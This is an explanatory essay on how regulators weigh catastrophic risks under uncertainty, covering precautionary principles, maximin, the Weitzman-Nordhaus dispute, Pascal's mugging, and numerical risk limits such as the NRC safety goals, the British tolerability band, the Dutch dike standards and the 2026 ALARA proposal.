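The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. At the 1998 Wingspread conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further and called for precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect. *Beyond the precautionary principle* quotes a still stronger version, under which activities whose possible harms people do not fully understand "should not proceed".

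The weak form of the precautionary principle is easy to accept. Sunstein (2002) criticizes the principle in *The Paralyzing Principle* but calls this form sensible, because regulators may have good reason to limit a carcinogen before they can prove that low doses are harmful. In the laboratory case, the weak form prevents the ministry from rejecting containment merely because the experts disagree. It does not settle how much to spend, and the Rio text requires measures to be cost-effective, so officials still need a calculation like the one above.

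Under the strong form, the ministry must refuse permission. Sunstein objects that the same reasoning also rules out refusing. The research might lead to a vaccine that stops a natural pandemic, so a ban could also cause harms that nobody fully understands. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, finds the same difficulty with missile defence, which might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one, and with artificial intelligence, which might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

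A defender of the principle could answer that it covers only new activities, not the decision to leave things as they are. That would make the principle usable, but it would ignore people who die because a vaccine was never developed. Stopping an existing activity can also do harm, as countries that closed reactors after Fukushima found.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Sunstein (2006) proposes a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommending precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. He also relies on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because cost-benefit analysis is hardest when nobody knows the probabilities.

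One rule for that situation is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied literally to the laboratory, maximin has the strange result of ranking containment below doing nothing. The worst outcome is a pandemic either way, because containment only makes one less likely, but with containment the ministry has also spent $100 million. A ban would rank first only if it removed the danger of a pandemic, which it cannot do because pandemics also arise naturally. Phillips-Robins argues more generally that maximin gives policymakers no guidance, because every available policy leaves some chance of a pandemic.

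In a 2024 article, Sunstein accepts that maximin needs limits. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it suitable when three conditions are all met: the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options almost impossible to accept. Sunstein doubts that real policy disputes often meet the second condition, because eliminating the worst cases of climate change or AI would mean giving up a great deal.

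He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the precaution would cost. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst, maximin favours a ban, but a sensible regulator could accept the possible loss. Maximin suits the laboratory much better, because a single pandemic would cancel 2,000 years of its benefits. But a country cannot apply maximin to every hazard. If it spent heavily on each of 1,000 catastrophes of unknown probability, it might have nothing left for serious dangers with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

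Past uses of maximin are another reason to apply it with care. Sunstein notes that scholars once recommended it for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

### Whether officials can do without probabilities

Phillips-Robins argues against maximin with the example of a new heart drug. The drug will probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug, which is clearly wrong. However, the experts here can estimate a probability, and Sunstein's argument for maximin is strongest when nobody can. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such cases, which theorists call "deep uncertainty", exist.

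Phillips-Robins thinks the idea makes no sense for people who have to make decisions. He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we can treat people as if they assign a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. If the ministry approves the laboratory without containment on economic grounds, it acts as if the chance of an escape is below 1 in 9,000, even if it declines to name a figure.

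He also discusses the "Dutch book" argument, which aims to show that people whose implied probabilities are inconsistent will lose money. Suppose someone sells a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if an escape occurs, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it does not. Anyone who buys both pays 80 cents and is certain to collect $1. The usual reply is that nobody has to bet, but Phillips-Robins argues that a government cannot decline, because doing nothing is also a policy with consequences.

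In a passage that Phillips-Robins quotes, however, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that anyone who puts a probability on a catastrophic pandemic, a nuclear war or a robot takeover is misleading people. They think people can talk about such events only in stories. A story can reveal what a calculation omits. An engineer who imagined a flood in the pump room would have noticed the danger left out of a simple multiplication. But a story about a pathogen escaping through a broken filter does not show whether a better filter is worth $100 million or $10 billion.

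Sunstein agrees with Kay and King that deep uncertainty exists. He argues that a choice reveals what someone believes but does not show that the belief has any basis. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would base regulation on those probabilities. But he thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give a range for the probability, such as between 1 and 5 percent.

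Sunstein's position seems the most useful for an institution. The 1-in-9,000 threshold shows what the ministry would have to believe to reject containment. The ministry can then ask whether any evidence supports that belief, without pretending to know the exact probability.

### When the worst cases dominate

The calculation so far assumes that every escape costs exactly $1 trillion. Real pandemics vary enormously, and Phillips-Robins notes that the few with the highest death tolls outweigh all the others. Statisticians call such a distribution "fat-tailed", because extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Share prices are another example. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the main American index was 50.3 percent. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest would have been about 16 percent.

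Suppose that 1 in 20 escapes would cost $100 trillion. The average loss per escape then rises to about $6 trillion, and containment is worth buying if the yearly chance of an escape is at least 1 in 54,000. An analyst who considered only the typical pandemic would set that threshold six times too high, at 1 in 9,000.

The expected loss may also grow without limit as the analyst adds worse cases. Suppose a hazard has a 1-in-10 chance of costing $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in the loss is 20 times less likely. These cases add $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on to the expected loss, which never exceeds $200 million. If each tenfold increase is only 5 times less likely, they add $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and so on, and the total has no limit.

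The economist Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that something similar can happen whenever people are unsure how widely outcomes can vary. His argument, which he called the "dismal theorem", has three steps.

1. Analysts have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited evidence. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, uncertainty about its spread gives their forecast a fat tail. The probability of a fall of size x in the logarithm of consumption then declines roughly as 1/xᵐ, where m is larger when there is more evidence.
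2. An extra dollar matters more to poor people than to rich people. On a standard assumption, its value grows as e^(ηx), where η measures aversion to risk.
3. An exponential eventually outgrows any power of x. However much evidence there is, the value of the extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls, and the expected value of extra consumption in the future has no upper limit.

Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has for a little protection against the worst futures. Weitzman's main example was global warming. He put the chance of warming above 10°C over about two centuries at 5 percent, and above 20°C at 1 percent, and called these figures "unbelievably crude". He also listed asteroids, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" as possible catastrophes. Asteroids worried him much less than the climate, because astronomers know enough about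 orbits and past collisions to be confident that the probability of a large impact is very small.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). He objected that the theorem treats the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. On that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting were 1 in 10^1,000,000. The result is also infinite only if the tail is very fat compared with people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and judged that an infinite result would require an aversion to risk at least twice the value Weitzman considered plausible.

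He also pointed out that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids would have no bearing on which policy to choose. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the theorem applies, although unlikely extremes sometimes matter a great deal.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argued that the amount worth paying depends heavily on where the analyst caps the loss. His original article compares caps of 99 percent and 99.9 percent of consumption. With his value for risk aversion, an extra dollar after a 99 percent loss is worth 10,000 times as much as today, and after a 99.9 percent loss it is worth a million times as much. Analysts cannot tell from data on ordinary years which cap is right.

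Nordhaus argues more convincingly about whether expected losses are infinite, and Weitzman about how much the finite estimates depend on their assumptions. Past national slumps are also weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because a country in crisis can still trade with others and receive aid. An institution that faces a fat-tailed hazard should therefore publish its results under several assumptions about the worst cases, and say whether they lead to different decisions.

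### Pascal's mugging

The opposite worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a tiny invented probability could justify anything if the claimed disaster is large enough. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600 million. Ord and colleagues' formula gave a probability of about one in a million for a disaster that experts had put at one in a billion. A critic who simply asserted a chance of 1 in 1,000 could demand $600 billion by the same calculation.

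An easy defence is to ignore every probability below some cut-off. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies treat small and uncertain risks as zero. But a cut-off can also be abused. An agency that ignores any yearly probability below 1 in 100,000 could dismiss 1,000 separate hazards at 1 in 200,000 each, although the chance of at least one occurring in a given year is about 1 in 200. Weitzman objected to the argument that small, imprecise probabilities "should be set precisely to 0".

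Acting on small probabilities also raises a philosophical problem. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. But if they repeat this trade often enough, they end up giving up a near-certain chance of saving a million lives for a tiny chance of saving an enormous number, and it is hard to say which trade was the mistake.

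Phillips-Robins finds a more practical answer in Bayesian statistics, where analysts combine a new claim with what they already know about similar claims. Suppose the effects of one type of programme follow a bell curve centred on zero, mostly within about 100 lives either way, and the margin of error on any claim is as large as the claim itself. If a programme claims it will save 100 lives, officials should expect it to save 50. They should expect fewer as the claim grows beyond 100, with about 10 for a claim of 1,000 and about 0.01 for a claim of a million.

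This works well against a mugger who offers only a claim. It is less reliable for pandemics, because it assumes that effects follow a bell curve, and Weitzman argued that the effects of catastrophes may not. Officials should ask what supports the probability apart from the speaker's word. The pessimist's 1 in 1,000 would deserve attention if it came from records of past laboratory escapes, but very little if it had no source and rose whenever someone questioned the expense.

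### Written reasons and Circular A-4

Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should do a cost-benefit analysis that includes the uncertainty in the important figures, and also explain in words why the action makes sense. The written explanation matters most when the result depends on a very low probability of an enormous loss. He expects the duty to give reasons to improve decisions, because officials would think more carefully and consult outside experts. He also gives a political reason for keeping cost-benefit analysis, which is so entrenched in American regulation that an attempt to replace it would probably fail.

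His main proposal was for Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on regulatory analysis, to cover catastrophic and existential risks explicitly. Because the circular applies only to formal rulemaking, he also proposed that each relevant agency submit a yearly plan with estimates of such risks and proposals for reducing them. As of 2022, he wrote, no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of preventing pandemics or bioterrorist attacks, or of regulating dangerous AI.

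According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, OMB issued the revised circular on 9 November 2023 and began applying it to proposed rules on 1 March 2024. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which Phillips-Robins had wanted to amend. The reversal followed President Trump's Executive Order 14192, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports.

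The change matters for distant disasters because it alters the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future gains and losses. The 2003 circular uses standard rates of 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version used 2 percent. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 rate fell gradually to 1.1 percent for effects from 2164 to 2172. The table applies constant rates to a $1 trillion disaster a century from now that a $100 million precaution today would prevent.

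| Discount rate | Value today of the loss | Probability at which the precaution pays |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | $1.2 billion | About 9 percent |
| 3 percent | $52 billion | 1 in 520 |
| 2 percent | $138 billion | 1 in 1,380 |

The choice between 7 and 2 percent changes the threshold by a factor of 120, which is more than the disagreement between the two laboratory experts.

### What institutions do in practice

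Institutions usually try to buy information first. If the ministry requires containment on present knowledge, it can expect a net benefit of about $350 million a year. If a study could establish which expert is right, the ministry would keep the containment if the pessimist was right, for a net benefit of $300 million, and drop it if the optimist was, for $490 million. The average is $395 million, so the study is worth up to about $45 million for each year that the laboratory runs. A study that could not change the decision would be worth nothing by this measure. Astronomers' surveys of asteroids are a real example of buying information.

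The 2003 circular lets agencies consider deferring a decision while they gather data, but warns that delay also has costs. Sunstein adds that agencies can rarely calculate these costs, because they lack the information they are waiting for.

Institutions also prefer steps that they can reverse. The ministry could require containment during the study and relax it later, but it could not undo an escape. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares such a precaution to buying an "option", a payment now that keeps a choice open. But waiting is not always reversible. Weitzman estimates that about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere is still there after a century, so a government that waits to see how bad warming becomes cannot reverse it just by cutting emissions later.

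Finally, institutions publish their reasons, as Brookhaven did before it started its collider. Nuclear regulators also publish general safety goals, so they don't have to argue from first principles about every plant. If the ministry publishes its figures, outsiders can check whether an error in one of them would change the decision. For example, if containment prevented only half of all escapes, it would still be worth buying at any probability above 1 in 5,000. The average of the experts' estimates is 1 in 2,000, so the decision would stand.

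A bad argument for action might be that "an escape could kill millions and we cannot rule it out, so the research must stop." This gives no probability and leaves out both containment and the diseases that the research might prevent. The same argument would justify closing every hospital laboratory that handles dangerous samples.

If similar laboratories have operated for a total of 50 years without causing a pandemic, the 3/n rule excludes only yearly probabilities above 6 percent, which is 15 times the level at which a ban would be justified. It would therefore be a mistake to argue that there is no basis for regulation because no such laboratory has ever caused a pandemic and the experts disagree.

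A bad justification is harder to recognise when it looks like careful analysis. An economist could take the geometric mean of the experts' estimates, 1 in 10,000, and correctly calculate that containment would cost $10 million a year more than it saves. But the conclusion reverses if the probability is 1 in 9,000, and a minister who sees only the final figure can't know that.

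## Setting a limit on tolerable risk

American law has never set a numerical standard for reactor safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and leaves the regulator to decide what that means. Until the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of defence against them, because they had no method for calculating the risk that remained. After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its approach to safety more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) records how the agency arrived at the figures it published in 1986.

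### The American safety goals

The NRC began with the principle that a nuclear plant should cause its neighbours "no significant additional risk to life and health". It then took "no significant" to mean an increase of at most 0.1 percent in the risks people already faced.

1. An average American had a chance of about 5 in 10,000 a year of dying in an accident of any kind, and about 2 in 1,000 of dying of cancer. In a country of 240 million people, that means 120,000 accidental deaths and 480,000 cancer deaths a year.
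2. One-tenth of one percent of these risks is 5 in 10 million a year for a prompt death from a reactor accident, and 2 in a million a year for a fatal cancer.
3. The goal for prompt deaths applies to the average person living within a mile of the plant's boundary. The goal for cancer applies to people within ten miles.

If 10,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the first goal allows an average of one prompt death among them every 200 years.

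The 0.1 percent figure was a judgement. The commissioners thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and they added that a larger increase would not necessarily be significant. Others proposed looser limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed person, four times the sum of the NRC's two figures. Chauncey Starr of the electric utilities' research institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which he compared with the ordinary risks of daily life.

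Because the goal is tied to other risks, the risk a reactor is allowed to impose goes up if more Americans die in car crashes, even though nothing has changed at the plant.

Checking a plant directly against a neighbour's chance of death is difficult because analysts have to follow an accident from the melting fuel through the containment building, the weather and the evacuation, and every stage adds uncertainty. NRC staff therefore use limits on two earlier events instead. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release, meaning a serious escape of radioactivity before the people nearby can leave, less than once in 100,000.

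Dividing the health goals by these frequencies gives the conditions under which a plant that meets the substitutes also meets the goals. The average person within a mile must have at most a 5 percent chance of dying promptly after a large early release (5 in 10 million divided by 1 in 100,000). The average person within ten miles must have at most a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer from each core-damage accident. The two substitutes also imply that the containment must prevent a large early release in at least nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

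None of these figures is a legal limit. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff, described the goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain". The commissioners had decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A plant that misses a goal can keep its licence as long as officials judge its protection adequate. They base that judgement mainly on the plant's design, operation and compliance with the rules.

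The goals do affect what the NRC asks for. If a plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 per year and its owner wants to change the licence, the agency expects the change to lower the risk or leave it the same. The NRC's staff also use the goals to screen proposals for improvements beyond adequate protection. To order such an improvement, the agency must show that the gain in safety is substantial and worth the cost.

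### From one reactor to a fleet

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each has a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, there will be 0.044 accidents a year on average, or one every 23 years. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is 36 percent. Three accidents have occurred in about 20,000 reactor-years, so plants that only just met this figure would have accidents at close to the historical rate.

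If the world should accept at most one accident a century, the limit for each reactor has to be 1 in 44,000 a year. The Atomic Industrial Forum used similar reasoning in 1981. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across the expected fleet, so it proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor. The limit has to be recalculated when the fleet grows. President Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear output, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). At 1 in 10,000, the country's roughly 95 reactors would have one core-damage accident every 105 years on average. With four times as many reactors, each just as safe, there would be one every 26 years.

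Reactor designers have already aimed for a lower risk. In the 1990s, the electric utilities and General Electric adopted a goal for new reactors of a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per reactor per year, which would mean an average of one accident every 227 years for a fleet of 440. The NRC praised the goal but declined to make it a requirement.

The health goals have a similar gap, because they limit the risk to an average person regardless of how many people live nearby. A plant with 100,000 neighbours can cause 100 times as many expected deaths as a plant with 1,000 and still meet the goals. The goals also leave out lost land. The Fukushima accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed few or none of them. Afterwards, NRC staff gave the commissioners the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update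 the guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

### The British band

In 1998 the NRC's expert advisory committee suggested pairing each goal with an upper limit. The NRC would act at once if a risk exceeded the limit, weigh costs and benefits if it fell between the limit and the goal, and do nothing if it was below the goal. Travers replied that existing rules already worked in much the same way, and recommended no change.

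Britain had used such a scheme since 1988. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, published it after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor asked for a statement of what risk was tolerable. The HSE regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and will accept it only in extraordinary circumstances. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

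The courts had already defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway wall. The Court of Appeal held that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a chemical plant gives each of 2,000 neighbours a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000, and a new filter would halve that risk for 30 years. The filter would prevent 0.3 expected deaths (2,000 × 0.000005 × 30). If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £600,000, and a £1 million filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the plant's operator must buy the filter at any price up to £1.8 million.

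In Britain, the operator has to show that a further precaution would cost too much, whereas in the United States the NRC has to show that an improvement beyond adequate protection is worth making. This difference may matter as much as the figures, because the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is poor.

The British figure of 1 in 10,000 is a person's yearly chance of dying, whereas the American figure of 1 in 10,000 is a reactor's yearly chance of core damage. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths, which can be compared directly with the British figures, is one two-hundredth of the British upper limit and half the British "broadly acceptable" level.

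The upper limit of the British band is 100 times the lower limit. Most regulated activities fall between the two, so the upper limit rarely matters, and what the operator must do depends on how people interpret "reasonably practicable".

### Dutch dikes

In 1953 a North Sea storm broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed the Delta Committee, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the new dikes should be. In a 1956 article he looked for the height that would minimize the total cost of construction and future flood damage.

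Let k be the cost of raising a dike by one metre, and W the damage a flood would do. Raising the dike by x metres reduces the yearly probability of a flood from p₀ to p₀e^(−αx), where α measures how quickly high water becomes rarer. With a discount rate of δ, all future flood losses are worth p₀e^(−αx) × W/δ today. The total cost is:

kx + p₀e^(−αx) × W/δ

It is lowest when another centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the losses it prevents. The yearly flood probability at that height is:

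p = kδ / (αW)

Suppose an extra metre of dike height costs $100 million and makes a flood ten times less likely (so α is 2.3). If a flood would cost $20 billion and the discount rate is 2 percent, the best flood probability is about 1 in 23,000 a year. If the property behind the dike doubles in value, the best probability halves. This extends the cost-loss rule to a case where officials can buy as much or as little protection as they like.

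For the densely populated centre of Holland, van Dantzig's method gave a risk limit of about 1 in 125,000 per year. The committee recommended dikes that could withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, partly because a dike built for that level would not fail as soon as the water reached it.

Van Dantzig's rule gives the best protection to the places with the most property, which is efficient but hard to defend to people on a poor, thinly populated polder. New standards that took effect on 1 January 2017 therefore set a minimum level of protection for everyone: nobody behind a main dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. For example, if a flood would kill 1 percent of residents and leave no time to evacuate, the dike must keep the yearly probability of flooding below 1 in 1,000. The government then set stricter standards where cost-benefit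 analysis or the danger of very many deaths at once justified them.

The 2017 standards limit the probability of a flood, while the older ones set the water level a dike had to withstand. A dike can fail at a lower water level if seepage washes out the sand underneath, so the new measure is closer to what residents care about, though it is harder to calculate.

The law sets two flood probabilities for each stretch of dike, such as 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,000. When the estimated probability rises above 1 in 3,000, the authority responsible must start preparing to strengthen the dike. That leaves time for the work before the probability reaches 1 in 1,000, the legal maximum. All the main dikes must comply by 2050.

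### Samples from Mars

Planners of the joint American and European mission to bring rocks back from Mars used a stricter kind of target. The probability that the whole mission would release even one unsterilised Martian particle into the Earth's environment had to be below one in a million. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended applying this limit to particles as small as 0.01 micrometres, about the size of the smallest known viruses.

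The planners used this number to limit the chance of a release, which engineers can analyse. They left out the probability that the particle is alive or dangerous, because nobody knows whether Martian organisms exist or how much harm one would do. Like core damage frequency, the target is a substitute for the harm itself. It does not come from background risks, as the NRC's goals do, or from costs, as van Dantzig's optimum does.

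Showing that a spacecraft meets the target is difficult. If a capsule has a 1-in-1,000 chance of landing too hard and its seals have a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking, the chance of both is one in a million only if the two failures are independent. By the 3/n rule, confirming that figure from experience would take three million missions without a leak. The target also applies to each mission separately, so ten missions that each just met it would have a combined chance of a leak of about 1 in 100,000.

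| Approach | Figure | What it covers | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety goals | 5 in 10 million a year (prompt death); 2 in a million (cancer) | An average neighbour's risk | The plant keeps its licence if its protection is adequate |
| British band | 1 in 10,000 a year | Any member of the public's risk of death | The activity must change or stop |
| Dutch floods | 1 in 100,000 a year, with stricter standards in places | A resident's risk of death | The authority must strengthen the dike |
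| Mars samples | 1 in a million per mission | Release of one particle | Engineers must change the design |

### Weighing one large accident against many small ones

A plant that kills one person every ten years has the same expected deaths per year as one with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000. To show the difference, regulators plot an F-N curve, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. They usually draw it on logarithmic scales and add a straight line that the curve should stay below. In 1967 the British nuclear official F. R. Farmer proposed an early diagram of this kind, which measured accidents by the radioactive iodine they would release.

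The slope of the line shows how much extra weight large accidents receive. The HSE has said that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance of happening is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually draw a line through this point on which accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The traditional Dutch guideline for chemical plants required such accidents to be 100 times rarer.

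| Deaths in one accident | British line | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the two countries' limits differ by a factor of 10,000. Limits could also vary widely within a single proposal. In 1981 engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, suggested two alternative limit lines for American plants. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, one would have allowed 100 cancer deaths and the other 0.1.

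When the NRC's advisers drafted trial goals in 1980, they proposed giving large accidents a small extra weight. They would raise the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. People who favour such weights argue that a disaster does more harm than its death toll suggests, because it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community that would have recovered from a series of separate deaths.

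The objection is that the weight can lead a government to save fewer lives. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. One would prevent 100 separate fatal accidents a year, with one death each. The other would remove a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 5,000, which is 50 expected deaths a year. With the exponent of 1.2, the first measure scores 100 and the second 275, so the government would choose the second, even though it is expected to save half as many people.

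In 1984, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues argued that the death toll is a poor guide to how much an accident disturbs society. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it transformed American nuclear regulation. An agency that worries about such effects would do better to estimate them separately than to guess at an exponent for the death toll.

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that even a line without extra weight can give strange results. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people, with a yearly chance of 1.5 in 10,000, fails the British test, although it causes only 0.015 expected deaths a year. A plant whose curve lies just below the line all the way from 1 death to 1,000 passes, although it causes about 0.075 expected deaths a year, five times as many. F-N curves are therefore more useful for showing officials where the danger lies than for deciding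 automatically what to permit.

The NRC's final goals of 1986 included neither a line of this kind nor an extra weight for large accidents.

### The American dispute over "as low as reasonably achievable"

For about 50 years, American radiation rules have had two parts. The first limits doses to 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a whole-body CT scan gives about 1. The second requires anyone who uses radioactive material to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below those limits. This duty, known as ALARA, closely resembles the British rule.

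On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish that duty but keep the dose limits. An executive order of May 2025 had directed it to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra rem adds the same cancer risk, however low the dose. The NRC kept the model. According to a law firm's summary of the proposal (Mondaq, 2026), the agency considered setting a dose below which radiation counts as safe but found no scientific support for one.

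In place of ALARA, the NRC wants a "graded approach", with more precautions as doses rise. This would keep existing requirements that employers train workers who can expect more than 0.1 rem a year and measure individual doses above 0.5 rem. A new provision would let some workers receive up to 10 rem in one year if they stay within 25 rem over five years. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC would also loosen the constraint on doses from radioactive releases, from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC calculates that this would raise the risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 percent.

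The case for the change is that "reasonably" has no clear meaning. The NRC says people have read ALARA as a demand to keep reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to having a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* also quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, who thought ALARA was a fair idea but said it forced companies into ever stricter measures in practice. Nieh expects companies that design small new reactors to benefit most.

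Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that ALARA has kept exposures very low and that companies will lose their incentive to keep them low without it. The linear model supports this objection. The NRC's cancer figures imply a risk of roughly 5 in 10,000 per rem, so each year of exposure at the full public limit of 0.1 rem gives a person an added 1-in-20,000 chance of fatal cancer. That is 25 times the NRC's safety goal for cancer. The comparison is imperfect because the dose limit protects the most exposed person, while the goal applies to an average one. But it suggests that the limit was never meant to provide all the protection.

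Two health physicists interviewed by Nuclear News partly supported the proposal. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA, but said the proposal does not acknowledge key studies that support the linear model. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University liked the graded approach but thought employers should measure individual doses starting at 0.1 rem. She also objected to allowing higher doses in some years without considering a worker's lifetime total.

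Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits*, by contrast, calls the proposed changes timid because they keep the linear model. It favors the fixed limits that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory recommended, which are 5 rem for workers and 0.5 rem for the public, five times the present public limit.

The NRC estimates that industry would save only $9.53 million a year, and Bahadori pointed out that this gain could disappear if workers asked for more pay in return for higher doses. The agency also weakened its own case by standing by its 2021 answer to earlier petitions against ALARA, in which it said the rule requires reasonable measures rather than the lowest possible dose.

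Putting a dollar value on avoided radiation would show companies when they can stop reducing doses, without ending their duty to reduce them. NRC guidance already gives an example of $5,200 for each rem that a precaution spares one person, or about $10 million per fatal cancer. At that value, a shield that spares two workers 1 rem each is worth $10,400, so a rule could require companies to buy it at $2,000 but not at $50,000. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA but concluded that this would probably not end the confusion. Its proposal lets companies use such calculations to decide whether to add protection, but appears to leave them freer than ALARA did to skip a cheap precaution when doses are within the limits.

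The change was not final by early December 2026. The NRC refused requests for more time, and public comments closed on 31 August, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026). According to WXXI News, the rule could take effect early in 2027. Another rule under the same order, on reactor licence hearings, is already final and was published on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

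### How limits fail

Setting a limit can lead people to treat an estimate as more exact than it is. Suppose an analyst's middle estimate of a reactor's core damage frequency is 1 in 20,000 per year, with a 5 percent chance that the true figure is above 1 in 2,000. The middle estimate is well within the NRC's goal of 1 in 10,000, but the NRC compares its goals with the mean, which high possibilities pull upwards. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1 in 7,500, so the same reactor misses the goal. A regulator should say in advance which average it will use, and should not treat 0.9 in 10,000 as safe and 1.1 in 10,000 as dangerous.

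Risk estimates leave out some hazards. The NRC excluded sabotage from its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. That was honest, but a plant can meet every numerical goal and still be easy to sabotage.

People can also adjust an estimate until it passes. Suppose a careful analysis multiplies five uncertain inputs and gives an estimate of 1 in 4,000, which is too high. Making each input 20 percent more favourable lowers the estimate to about 1 in 12,000, and the plant passes. Each change may be defensible, so this can happen without anyone lying. An engineer will search for pessimistic assumptions to correct if the plant fails, but has little reason to search for missed hazards if it passes. At an NRC workshop in 1999, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, expressed doubt about such estimates and fear that revised goals would serve to relax the rules.

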